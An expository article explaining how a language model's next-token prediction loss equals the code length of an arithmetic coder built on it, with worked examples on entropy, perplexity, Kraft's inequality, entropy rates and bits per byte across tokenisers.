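# Next-token prediction loss as an information rate: language modelling read as sequential code length

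## What does the loss of a language model measure?

A language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each item that could come next. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first train them to predict each item in a very large body of text from the items before it. The next-token prediction loss is the score on that task, and lower is better. Engineers track it during training and use it to compare models. The sum of the losses over a text is also the number of bits, or binary digits, that an ideal code built on the model would need to store that text exactly. The proof uses only the rules of probability and one property of the logarithm.

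### Tokens and the next-token distribution

The items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. Most English tokens are close to whole words, often with a space attached. Other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

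The running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for", simplified so that only four words can follow. The network gives each candidate a score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of the results, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Since *e* raised to any power is positive, no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Older models, by contrast, estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in a corpus, so they gave a probability of zero to any sequence missing from it, and a single zero in a test text makes the loss infinite.

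An autoregressive model works from left to right, with each distribution conditional on the tokens before it. It gives a probability to the first token, then to the second given the first, then to the third given the first two, and so on.

### The training objective

Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. The per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came:

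$$\ell_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the parameters, in many small steps, to lower the average of this quantity over a text of $n$ tokens:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The loss on a token depends only on the probability the model gave that token. If "all" follows "So long and thanks for", the toy model's loss is $-\log_2 0.44$, about 1.18 bits, however the remaining 0.56 was spread over the other words. If "that" follows, the loss is 3.64 bits. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the other words affect the loss only by reducing the probability left for the actual word.

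The context at each step is always the true text. Suppose the model gives the highest probability to "all" after "So long and thanks for", but the next word in the text is "the". The context at the next position is then "So long and thanks for the". Jurafsky and Martin call this by its usual name, teacher forcing. The identity between loss and code length depends on it, so it is more than a training convenience.

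### Why a logarithm

The loss measures surprise. Let $f(p)$ be the surprise at an event of probability $p$. We require $f$ to be continuous and the surprises at two independent events to add, so that $f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)$. We also count the outcome of a fair coin flip as one unit of surprise, so that $f(1/2) = 1$. The only function that meets these conditions is $f(p) = -\log_2 p$.

Ten heads in a row have probability $2^{-10}$, so their surprise must be ten. If three independent repetitions of an event have a combined probability of 1/2, their surprises add up to one, so each is 1/3. The same argument fixes the surprise for every fractional power of 1/2, and continuity fixes it for all other probabilities. The result is $f(p) = -\log_2 p$, which assigns zero to a certain event.

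Claude Shannon, who founded information theory with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), had more practical reasons for choosing the logarithm. Adding one relay, a switch with two positions, to a group doubles the number of states the group can take, which adds one to the base-2 logarithm of that number. Two punched cards ought to hold twice as much information as one, and with a logarithmic measure they do. Shannon credited J. W. Tukey with the word "bit" for the base-2 unit.

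Each time the probability a language model gives to a token halves, the loss on that token rises by one bit. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, a token given 0.1 has a loss of 3.32 bits, and a token given one in a million has a loss of about 20 bits. A confident wrong prediction therefore adds many bits to the total, though a single one can have little effect on the average over a long text.

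The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Base *e* gives nats, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. The units are often confused in practice because software libraries such as PyTorch often compute the loss in base *e*, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. A loss of 2.0 logged by such a library is 2.0 nats, or 2.89 bits. Changing the unit doesn't change which of two models has the lower loss.

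### Entropy and cross-entropy

The loss concerns one outcome that has already happened. Entropy is its expected value when the probabilities are the true ones. For a source that produces outcome $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is largest when all are equally likely.

Jurafsky and Martin borrow an example from an information theory textbook, in which a bettor wants to send a bookmaker the name of one horse out of eight. Numbering the horses takes 3 bits per message. If the bettor picks the first horse half the time, the next three with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and each of the last four with probability 1/64, the entropy is 2 bits. A code that averages 2 bits gives the first horse the codeword 0, the next three 10, 110 and 1110, and the last four codewords of six digits.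 Each codeword is exactly $-\log_2 p$ digits long, where $p$ is the horse's probability, so its length equals the surprise of that horse being picked.

Cross-entropy covers the ordinary situation in which the probabilities in use are not the true ones. If $p$ is the source and $q$ the model,

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x)$$

The cross-entropy is the expected loss when $p$ generates the outcomes and $q$ determines the loss on each. A bettor who wrongly treated the eight horses as equally likely would use 3 bits for every message, while the entropy is 2 bits. The cross-entropy is never lower than the entropy.

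We can estimate a model's cross-entropy on English without knowing the true probabilities $p$ of English text. The formula uses $p$ only as weights, and a long sample of text already reflects those weights because more probable things appear in it more often. So the training objective $L$, which averages $-\log q$ over the tokens, estimates the model's cross-entropy on the kind of text in the sample, provided the model has not trained on that sample. Text from the training data gives an estimate that is too low.

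### From single tokens to the whole text

The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of a sequence into a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The factors on the right are the very numbers that an autoregressive model produces. Take the negative logarithm of both sides, and the product becomes a sum:

$$-\log p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

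The per-token losses add up exactly to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole text. This holds even though tokens are not independent, because each loss measures the surprise of a token given the tokens before it. It also depends on teacher forcing, which means that the model conditions on the actual earlier tokens of the text. If it conditioned on its own guesses instead, the per-token probabilities would belong to different texts, and their product would not be the probability of any one text.

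Jurafsky and Martin note that a simple language model without an end-of-sentence marker defines a separate probability distribution for each sentence length. If the model also predicts the marker as a token, the probabilities of all sentences of all lengths add up to one.

Take a text of four tokens, to which a model gave the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 as they came.

| Position | Probability of the token that came | Loss (bits) | Loss (nats) | Probability of the text so far | Total so far (bits) |
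|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.125 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 6.64 |

The total is 6.64 bits, or 4.61 nats. The probability of the whole text is 0.01, and $-\log_2 0.01$ is also 6.64. The last token contributes half of the total.

Real models show the same unevenness. Jurafsky and Martin use a small corpus of spoken questions about restaurants in Berkeley to build a model that predicts each word from the one before it. The model gives "I want English food", including its end marker, a probability of 0.000031, or about 15 bits. Nearly 10 of those bits come from "English", because the callers hardly ever said "want English".

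The sum can be read as a code length. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a message to which it assigns probability $p$, as the horse code did, so a code built on the language model would use 6.64 bits for the four-token text. Arithmetic coding is a practical method that comes very close to this length. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) write in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the expected length of such a code is the cross-entropy, which is also the objective used to train current models. Training a language model in the ordinary way therefore also trains a compressor.

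### Perplexity

Researchers often report the loss in another form. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits (or *e* raised to the average loss in nats, which gives the same number):

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{L} = p(x_1, \ldots, x_n)^{-1/n}$$

In the four-token example the average loss is 1.66 bits and the perplexity is 3.16, so the model's average loss is the same as that of a uniform guess among 3.16 options at every token. In a language of three colour words, a model that always gives each word probability 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on every text. A second model, which always gives "red" probability 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each, has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue".

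Because perplexity is an exponential, it can make differences between models look larger than they do in bits. Jurafsky and Martin report three models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word 170, and the one that used the previous two words 109, or about 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word. The ideal code for the whole test set would be about 4.7 million bits shorter under the last model than under the first. Perplexity and bits per token are comparable only between models that split the text into the same tokens, since a model with smaller tokens makes more predictions per page, each of them easier on average.

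### Where the idea came from

In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov marked 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and worked out how the chance of a vowel depended on the one or two letters before it. Shannon linked this kind of prediction to transmission in 1948. Telegraphers already gave E, the most common English letter, the shortest signal, a single dot. Shannon treated a source of messages as a random process that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it, and asked how many bits per symbol an encoder must send. He set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and the loss of a language model ignores it too. A word that carries the whole point of a sentence adds the same loss as a word that completes a cliché if the model gave them the same probability.

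Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon turned prediction into a game. A person guesses the next letter of an unfamiliar passage, learns whether the guess was right, is told the letter if it was wrong, and then moves on to the next. Jurafsky and Martin explain the pretraining of language models as the same game, except that each correction also changes the model's parameters.

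Shannon wrote a dash for each right guess and the true letter for each wrong one. The resulting line is mostly dashes, yet he argued that it contains the same information as the passage. An identical twin of the guesser, who always makes the same guess in the same situation, could recover the passage from this line by writing their own guess at each dash and copying each letter. Shannon sketched a communication system on this plan, with the same prediction device at both ends and only the reduced text sent between them. Unlike a human guesser, a language model has such a twin, because two copies of one program, run in the same way, give the same probabilities for the same context. Those probabilities also show how nearly right each guess was, which Shannon's dashes did not.

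## How does a chain of predictions become a compressed file?

A language model can produce its own version of Shannon's reduced text, in which dashes stood for the letters that the reader had guessed. *LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) used LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to rank all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary from most to least likely at every position, then replaced each token of the text with its rank, counting from zero. If the model ranks "reading" first and "writing" second after "My first attempt at", then "writing" becomes a 1. Most of the ranks are zero, so zlib, an ordinary compression program, shrinks them well. A million tokens of text8, a test file of Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces, compressed to 1.08 bits per character.

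The model's summed loss on the same text was only 0.71 bits per character. The ranks leave out the probabilities, so a rank of 0 looks the same whether the model gave the token a probability of 0.99 or 0.2. A code that uses the probabilities can compress the whole text, however long, to within two bits of the summed loss.

### Code lengths as probabilities

A code gives each possible message a string of bits, its codeword. In a prefix-free code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder can tell where each one ends without any separator. The bettor's code for eight horses is prefix-free. The codeword 0 belongs to the first horse, and every other codeword starts with 1. Leon Kraft published the rule that governs such codes in a 1949 master's thesis. If $l(x)$ is the length of the codeword for message $x$, then

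$$\sum_x 2^{-l(x)} \le 1$$

A string of bits can be read as an address on the line from 0 to 1. A first bit of 0 selects the lower half of the line, a 1 selects the upper half, and each further bit halves what is left. A codeword of length $l$ therefore covers an interval of width $2^{-l}$. If one codeword were the beginning of another, the longer one's interval would lie inside the shorter one's. This never happens in a prefix-free code, so the intervals don't overlap and their widths add up to at most 1. MacKay (2003), in *Symbol Codes*, pictures the line as a budget of 1 from which each codeword takes $2^{-l}$, so a one-bit codeword uses half of it.

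Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix-free code with those lengths. If we lay the intervals side by side, widest first, each one starts at a multiple of its own width and so corresponds to a bit string. These strings form the code.

Positive numbers that add up to no more than one can serve as probabilities, so a prefix-free code implies a probability of $2^{-l(x)}$ for every message $x$. If these probabilities add up to less than one, the code wastes the remainder on codewords that no message uses. For the horse code, they add up to exactly one and match the horses' true chances.

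To go from probabilities to a code, round each surprise up to a whole number of bits:

$$l(x) = \lceil -\log_2 p(x) \rceil$$

Rounding $-\log_2 p(x)$ up to a whole number $l(x)$ makes $2^{-l(x)}$ no larger than $p(x)$, so the sum of $2^{-l(x)}$ over all $x$ is at most one and a prefix-free code with these lengths exists. Each codeword is less than one bit longer than $-\log_2 p(x)$. Apart from this rounding, choosing a code is equivalent to choosing a probability distribution. Shortening a codeword by one bit doubles its share of the line, which leaves less for the other codewords.

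### Why whole bits per token are wasteful

Rounding matters a great deal if we do it at every token. The toy model gave "all", "the", "your" and "that" probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Rounding up gives codewords of 2, 2, 3 and 4 bits, averaging 2.31 bits against an entropy of 1.75. David Huffman's 1952 method, which finds the best prefix-free code for a single symbol, gives lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, averaging 1.79. This is close to the entropy because none of the four words is very likely.

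Huffman coding does badly when one symbol is nearly certain, because a codeword can't be shorter than one bit. A token predicted at 0.99 has a loss of 0.0145 bits, so a run of 1,000 such tokens has a total loss of 14.5 bits but takes 1,000 bits to encode one token at a time. Witten, Neal and Cleary (1987), in *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*, put the excess at up to one bit per symbol and pointed out that it grows as models improve, because better models predict more symbols with probabilities close to one. The course notes *Data Compression With and Without Deep Probabilistic Models* describe a model with an entropy of about 0.3 bits per symbol, which they call typical of modern machine-learning methods for lossy compression. With such a model, any code that works symbol by symbol takes more than three times as many bits as necessary.

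Valmeekam and colleagues encoded text8 using LLaMA-7B's probabilities, rounding each token's codeword length up to a whole number of bits. The encoded text took 0.845 bits per character, 19% more than the summed loss. The rounding added about 0.6 bits per token.

One remedy is to code several tokens together, so that the rounding happens once per block. But a Huffman code needs a list of every possible block, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion pairs and 33 trillion triples. If the whole text were coded as one block, rounding would add less than one bit in total. The Kraft inequality guarantees that such a code exists, but its codebook would be too large to write out.

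### Encoding the four-token text

Arithmetic coding gets the benefit of coding the whole text as one giant block without needing a codebook. It assigns each possible text its own interval between 0 and 1, with a width equal to the probability the model gives that text. The encoder computes only the interval for the text it has to send, then writes down a number inside it.

The encoder starts with the whole line, written [0, 1), which includes 0 but not 1. At each position it divides the current interval among all the tokens in the vocabulary, in a fixed order, and gives each token a piece in proportion to its probability. It keeps the piece that belongs to the token that came and discards the rest. Write $p_t$ for the probability of that token and $c_t$ for the total probability of the tokens listed before it. The lower end $a_t$ and the width $w_t$ of the interval then follow from

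$$a_t = a_{t-1} + w_{t-1}\,c_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1}\,p_t$$

with $a_0 = 0$ and $w_0 = 1$.

The tokens in the four-token text with a total loss of 6.64 bits had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Suppose the tokens listed ahead of each one have total probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Position | $c_t$ | $p_t$ | Interval | Width | Bits settled so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | [0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
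| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | [0.25, 0.375) | 0.125 | 010 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | [0.275, 0.375) | 0.1 | 010 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | [0.335, 0.345) | 0.01 | 0101 |

The last column lists the bits that every point of the interval shares. The encoder can send them immediately, because later tokens only narrow the interval. After the first token the interval is the lower half of the line, so the first bit must be 0. The third token, with a loss of 0.32 bits, does not determine a new bit. Its loss still counts toward the code length, because the token shrinks the interval from 0.125 to 0.1 and the next token starts from this narrower interval. A code that gives each token its own codeword would have needed a full bit here.

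The encoder finishes by choosing a bit string whose own interval lies entirely inside [0.335, 0.345). The string 0101011 fits, because it covers the points from 43/128 to 44/128, or about 0.3359 to 0.3438. It is seven bits long, and the loss is 6.64 bits. A six-bit string would be too wide to fit, since it covers an interval of width 1/64, or about 0.016.

The interval's lower end, 0.335, is the total probability of all the four-token texts that come before this one in dictionary order. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about $10^{18}$ four-token texts, but the encoder found the sum with four steps of the model, because texts that share a beginning are next to one another in this order and it can add their probabilities all at once.

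### Decoding it

The decoder receives 0101011 and reads it as the number 43/128, or 0.3359375. It runs the same model as the encoder and divides the line in the same way. The number falls in [0, 0.5), which belongs to token 1, so the decoder outputs that token. It then subtracts $c_1$ and divides by $p_1$, which stretches the chosen piece back to the full line and moves the number to 0.671875.

With token 1 as context, the model gives the distribution for position 2. The number falls between 0.5 and 0.75, which is token 2's piece, and rescales to 0.6875. At position 3 it falls between 0.2 and 1, and rescales to 0.609375. At position 4 it falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which identifies the last token.

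The decoder cannot tell from the number alone where the text ends. After the fourth token the number has become 0.09375, which also corresponds to a token, so decoding could continue forever. *Introduction to Arithmetic Coding* (Said, 2004) lists two solutions: send the number of symbols first, or end the text with a special symbol that appears nowhere else. Many language models already predict an end-of-text token. If that token is used, the summed loss includes its loss and accounts for everything the decoder needs to be told about the text.

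The five-bit string 01011 is shorter than 0101011 and stands for 0.34375, which also lies in the final interval. It is shorter than the 6.64 bits of loss, but it works only if the decoder knows that the file stops there, so the end of the file carries some of the information. If other data followed, the decoder could read a number as high as 0.375, which belongs to a different text. Said gives a similar example in which a six-symbol message with a loss of 12.3 bits fits in 11, and notes that the trick saves one bit on average and that programmers rarely use it.

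### At most two bits for the whole text

The overhead has a bound that holds for every text and every model, provided the arithmetic is exact. Let $P$ be the probability of the whole text, which is also the width of its final interval, and let

$$L = \lceil -\log_2 P \rceil + 1$$

The strings of $L$ bits divide the line into equal steps of width $2^{-L}$. This width is at most $P/2$, because of the extra bit in $L$. Take the first step that begins at or above the lower end of the text's interval. It begins less than one step above that end, so it finishes less than two steps above it, and two steps are no wider than $P$. The whole step therefore lies inside the interval, and its $L$-bit address is a valid codeword. Since rounding up adds less than one bit,

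$$L < -\log_2 P + 2$$

If texts have equal length or finish with an end marker, different texts have separate intervals, so no codeword is the beginning of another (the code is prefix-free). Otherwise, the interval of a longer text lies inside the interval of its own opening words. The formula allows eight bits for the four-token text, but a seven-bit string happened to fit.

By the chain rule, $-\log_2 P$ for the whole sequence is the sum of the per-token losses. Coding the sequence as a whole adds less than two bits of rounding in total, instead of up to one bit per token. The 1,000 tokens predicted at 0.99 have a joint probability of about 0.000043, so their code needs at most 16 bits.

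Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) state the same bound in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* and relate it to the training objective. Because the bound holds for each text, it also holds on average over texts from any source, including one whose distribution differs from the model's. The expected code length is therefore at most the model's cross-entropy on complete texts plus two bits.

In practice a file consists of whole bytes. Witten and colleagues count two bits to end the message and up to seven more to fill the last byte. This overhead adds up to about one part in 100,000 to a text with a total loss of a million bits, but it can double the compressed size of a text of a few words.

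The coder that Valmeekam and colleagues built on LLaMA-7B compressed the text8 sample to 0.7101 bits per character, compared with a summed loss of 0.7093. The model had probably trained on Wikipedia, the source of text8, so all of their text8 figures may be lower than they would be on text the model hadn't seen. The comparison between codes still holds, because all of them used the same predictions.

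The gap between the loss and the actual compressed size is small enough that researchers often don't run the coder. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) train autoregressive models on sound recordings and estimate the compression directly from the loss. If each audio sample takes 16 bits in the raw file and the model's average loss is 8 bits per sample, the compressed file will be half the size.

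### Good and bad predictions

Because the coder accepts any probabilities, Said recommends that programmers keep it separate from the model. The model supplies a distribution at each position and the coder only narrows intervals, so a better model can replace the old one without any change to the coder.

A poor model makes the file longer, but the decoder can still recover the message exactly. Witten and colleagues encode the message "eaii!" with a six-symbol model that gives "i" and "!" a probability of 0.1 each. The whole message has a probability of 0.00006, which is a loss of 14 bits. A uniform guess among the six symbols would give a loss of 12.9 bits. Using the message's own symbol frequencies as the model lowers the loss to 9.6 bits, although the decoder would also need to know those frequencies.

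The exception is a token with probability zero. Its piece has width zero and contains no points, so no number can stand for a text that includes it. The logarithm in the formula for $L$ becomes infinite, so an infinite loss means that the text has no code. The fixed model that Witten and colleagues published, based on counts from a sample of English, therefore gives a count of one to every byte missing from the sample. This slightly lowers the probabilities of the bytes that do occur, but it lets the program encode any file. Language models avoid this problem because the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, though a computer may then round it to zero.

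### What the two sides must share

The compressed file contains neither the model nor its probabilities, so the decoder must already have the same model. The 6.64 bits in the example don't include the model's size. That size is large for a network with billions of parameters, and any claim about total compression must account for it.

The decoder must also have the same context as the encoder at each step. It recovers the text from left to right, so at position $t$ it knows only the tokens before $t$. The encoder has the full text and could predict far better by looking ahead, but the decoder couldn't reproduce those predictions. *Information Capacity* (2025), a proposal to rate language models by how well they compress text, notes that this restriction suits current large language models. The restriction also explains the role of teacher forcing, which conditions each prediction on the true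 earlier tokens. The decoder has those same tokens because it has already recovered them without error.

The probabilities may change over the course of the text. Said requires that the encoder compute them only from symbols the decoder already has, and that both sides follow the same rule.

The encoder and decoder must place the tokens on the interval in the same order. Any fixed order will do, such as the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary, because the order moves the pieces without changing their widths. If the decoder used a different order at position 4, the number 0.609375 could land on the wrong token, which would then become part of the context for every later prediction. Small differences in arithmetic can do the same damage, which is a real difficulty when the encoder and decoder run on different machines. Said points out that even coarse approximations are harmless as long as both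 sides make exactly the same ones.

### From Shannon to working code

Coding a message by its place on the line is as old as information theory. In his 1948 paper, Shannon sorted the messages by probability, added up the probabilities of those ahead of a given message, and used the leading binary digits of that total as the codeword. This requires a sorted list of all messages, which is infeasible for long texts. Witten and colleagues trace the basic concept of arithmetic coding to Peter Elias in the early 1960s, and Said notes that the step-by-step narrowing of intervals is also called Elias coding.

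With exact arithmetic, the interval's endpoints need more and more digits as the text grows. Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco independently published the first practical versions of arithmetic coding in 1976. According to the abstract of Rissanen's paper, his method does not need to group symbols into blocks, and its code length per symbol comes within a chosen margin of the entropy.

Few programmers adopted arithmetic coding at first, because computer arithmetic was slow and, according to Said, patents covered the most efficient versions. In 1987 Witten and colleagues still complained of a widespread belief that nothing could improve on Huffman coding. They printed a complete C program with the model in a separate module, and *Arithmetic Coding Revisited* (1998) lists that publication among the reasons the method later became popular. Alternatives now include asymmetric numeral systems,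 which Jarek Duda introduced in 2009. These replace exact probabilities with whole-number frequencies, which makes the output slightly longer. When Delétang and colleagues used large language models as compressors in 2023, they chose arithmetic coding and referred readers to the 1987 paper for a practical implementation.

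## In what sense is the loss a rate, and a rate per what?

The loss is a rate, in bits per token, in the sense that an arithmetic coder driven by a language model adds bits to its file for each token, more for a surprising token and fewer for a predictable one. The loss on one token, the entropy of one prediction and the average loss over a long text all have this unit, but their values can differ widely in the same text. The unit is also awkward because a token may be a single letter or a whole word.

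### Bits spent and bits expected

Write $C_n$ for the code length of the first $n$ tokens. Each new token adds its own loss:

$$C_n = C_{n-1} + \ell_n$$

The loss $\ell_n$ is the instantaneous rate at which the code length grows, and $C_n/n$ is the average rate so far. In the four-token text the losses were 1, 2, 0.32 and 3.32 bits, so the average rate after each token was 1, 1.5, 1.11 and 1.66 bits per token. The coder's actual output follows these losses only roughly, because it can write only whole bits.

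The entropy of the next-token distribution measures the model's uncertainty. It depends only on the model's probabilities, so we can compute it before the next token arrives, whereas the loss also depends on which token follows. After "So long and thanks for", the toy model's entropy is 1.75 bits, but the code uses 1.18 bits if "all" follows and 3.64 if "that" does. The average loss equals the entropy if the four words occur as often as the model predicts, but can differ otherwise. A more confident model might give "all" a probability of 0.99 and "the" the remaining 0.01. Its entropy is 0.08 bits, but its loss is 6.64 bits if "the" follows.

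If the text is a random sample from the model itself, the difference between its average loss and average entropy approaches zero as the text gets longer. Human text is not sampled from the model, so the two can differ even over a long text. If the total loss on such a text is well above the total entropy, the model was overconfident on it.

### When the average settles

The average rate over ten tokens is a poor guide to the next ten. Over a long text it may settle, and information theory gives conditions under which it must. The limit is the entropy rate of the source:

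$$h = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n} H(X_1, \ldots, X_n) = \lim_{n\to\infty} H(X_n \mid X_1, \ldots, X_{n-1})$$

Here $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ are the source's tokens, treated as random. No model can reach a lower long-run average on that source.

The limit exists if the source is stationary, meaning that a given run of tokens has the same probability at every position in the text. Extra context never raises the entropy of the next token on average, so in a stationary source the conditional entropies on the right never rise as $n$ grows. Since they can't go below zero, they approach a limit.

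A single text reaches this limit only if the source is also ergodic, which means that one long sample shows all of the source's patterns in their true proportions. A source that flips a coin once and then produces either children's stories or poetry forever is stationary, because every position has the same mixture of possibilities, but it isn't ergodic. Each text would settle at the rate of its own genre rather than at the entropy rate of the source, which is the mean of the two.

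The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem states that, for a stationary and ergodic source with finitely many symbols, the following holds with probability one:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \to h$$

Nearly every long text of $n$ tokens from a stationary ergodic source with entropy rate $h$ has a probability of roughly $2^{-nh}$, so about $2^{nh}$ texts share almost all of the probability. Shannon proved this for simple sources in 1948, and Brockway McMillan extended it to all stationary ergodic sources in 1953. Leo Breiman proved in 1957 that the code length per token, $-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p$, converges to $h$ with probability 1. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about $2^{14{,}966}$ possible texts of a thousand tokens. If the entropy rate is 3.7 bits per token, only about $2^{3{,}700}$ of them are typical, so each can be given a number about 3,700 bits long.

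The theorem concerns the source's true probabilities, which nobody knows for English. A similar result holds for a fixed model with a fixed-length context window. Once the window is full, the loss at each position is the same function of the predicted token and the tokens in the window. If the source is stationary and ergodic, the average loss therefore converges to the model's cross-entropy per token, which is never below $h$.

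Human text behaves somewhat like this. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories, each about 100 to 2,500 tokens long. A straight line fitted to the stories' summed losses against their lengths had a slope of 2.56 nats, or 3.69 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate of about one.

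However, individual stories scattered widely around the line. A single rate describes a collection well only if this scatter shrinks as the texts get longer. Zhong and colleagues report a proof that it shrinks in an idealised model where a text splits at random into smaller and smaller chunks, but no such proof exists for stories written by people.

The theorem's conditions hold only roughly for real text. The first line of a news report is unlike its tenth, so the source is not stationary. The rate also differs by genre. Zhong and colleagues found lower rates for children's stories than for general fiction, and higher ones for poetry. A reported loss is an average over one mixture of texts, so the same model would have a different loss on a different mixture.

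### A source rate, relative to a model

The loss is a source rate, the average number of bits per token that a particular code needs for a particular text. Channel capacity is also measured in bits per symbol, but it is the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry information with as few errors as we like. The loss does not depend on a channel, so the two quantities need comparing only when somebody wants to send the text. At 3.69 bits per token, a program that writes 20 tokens per second produces about 74 bits per second, which any channel with a higher capacity can carry.

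The rate depends on the model as well as the text. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) scored the same 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text with four open models. The loss was 0.76 bits per byte for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.68 for the 14-billion-parameter phi-4, and 0.93 for a version of the 8B Llama that DeepSeek had trained further on worked reasoning. An ideal code for the passage would therefore take about 330 bytes with the original 8B model and 465 with DeepSeek's version. The sample is too short to rank the first three models, whose confidence intervals overlap.

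### From tokens to bytes

These figures are per byte because losses per token are not comparable between models that split text differently. A byte is eight bits of the raw file, and an ordinary English letter takes one. Suppose a text of $B$ bytes splits into $n$ tokens with an average loss of $L$ nats. The total code length is $nL/\ln 2$ bits, and dividing by $B$ gives

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{nL}{B\ln 2} = \frac{L}{b\,\ln 2}$$

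where $b = B/n$ is the average number of bytes per token.

A model with a loss of 2.0 nats (2.885 bits) per token, whose tokens average 4 bytes, needs 2.885/4, or 0.72 bits per byte. A model with a loss of 1.6 nats (2.308 bits) per token, whose tokens average 3 bytes, needs 2.308/3, or 0.77 bits per byte. On a file of a million bytes, the first model makes 250,000 predictions and the second about 333,000. Their ideal codes come to about 90,000 and 96,000 bytes, so the model with the lower loss per token has the longer code.

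Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) converted loss per token to bits per character for two small open models in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. On English documents, OLMo2-1B had a loss of 2.67 nats per token and averaged 4.518 characters per token, which gives 0.85 bits per character. On Chinese web text, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.43 nats per token and averaged only 1.415 characters per token, which gives 3.50 bits per character. The losses per token differ by a factor of about 1.3, but the losses per character differ by a factor of about four, largely because a Chinese character is much closer to a whole word than an English letter is.

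Counting bytes does not make languages comparable either, because the number of bytes depends on the encoding. UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores most Chinese characters in three bytes, so 3.50 bits per character is about 1.2 bits per byte. UTF-16 stores them in two, so the same text under the same model would come out at 1.75 bits per byte, even though its code length in bits is unchanged. Bits per byte is a fair way to compare models on one file, but between languages or file formats, differences in the number of bytes can matter more than the quality of the predictions.

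### Does the choice of tokens change the code length?

Byte-pair encoding is the most common way to build a vocabulary. It starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a compression method. Delétang and colleagues reasoned that, because the text can be recovered exactly from its tokens, the choice of vocabulary should in theory not affect the code length. A larger vocabulary means fewer predictions, but each one is harder.

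"Language Modeling Is Compression" (2023) reports compression rates for Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Small Transformers were trained on the first 100 million bytes of an English Wikipedia file and tested on the first billion bytes of the same file. The table converts their compression rates to bits per byte.

| Vocabulary | 200,000 parameters | 6.4 million | 38 million |
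|---|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | 1.83 | 1.09 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.03 | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 tokens | 2.05 | 1.26 | 0.59 |
| 5,000 tokens | 1.85 | 1.37 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 tokens | 1.54 | 1.31 | 0.72 |

The smallest network did best with the largest vocabulary, and the largest did best with single bytes. One likely reason is that a tokeniser does some of the modelling in advance by storing common words whole, which helps a tiny network more. But the first tenth of the test file is the training file, which lowers every figure and probably helps the largest network most. The largest network's 0.51 bits per byte is below the 0.66 that the same paper reports for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on the same file. The experiment shows that the vocabulary can change the code length by 40%, but it is weak evidence that large models in general would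 do better with bytes.

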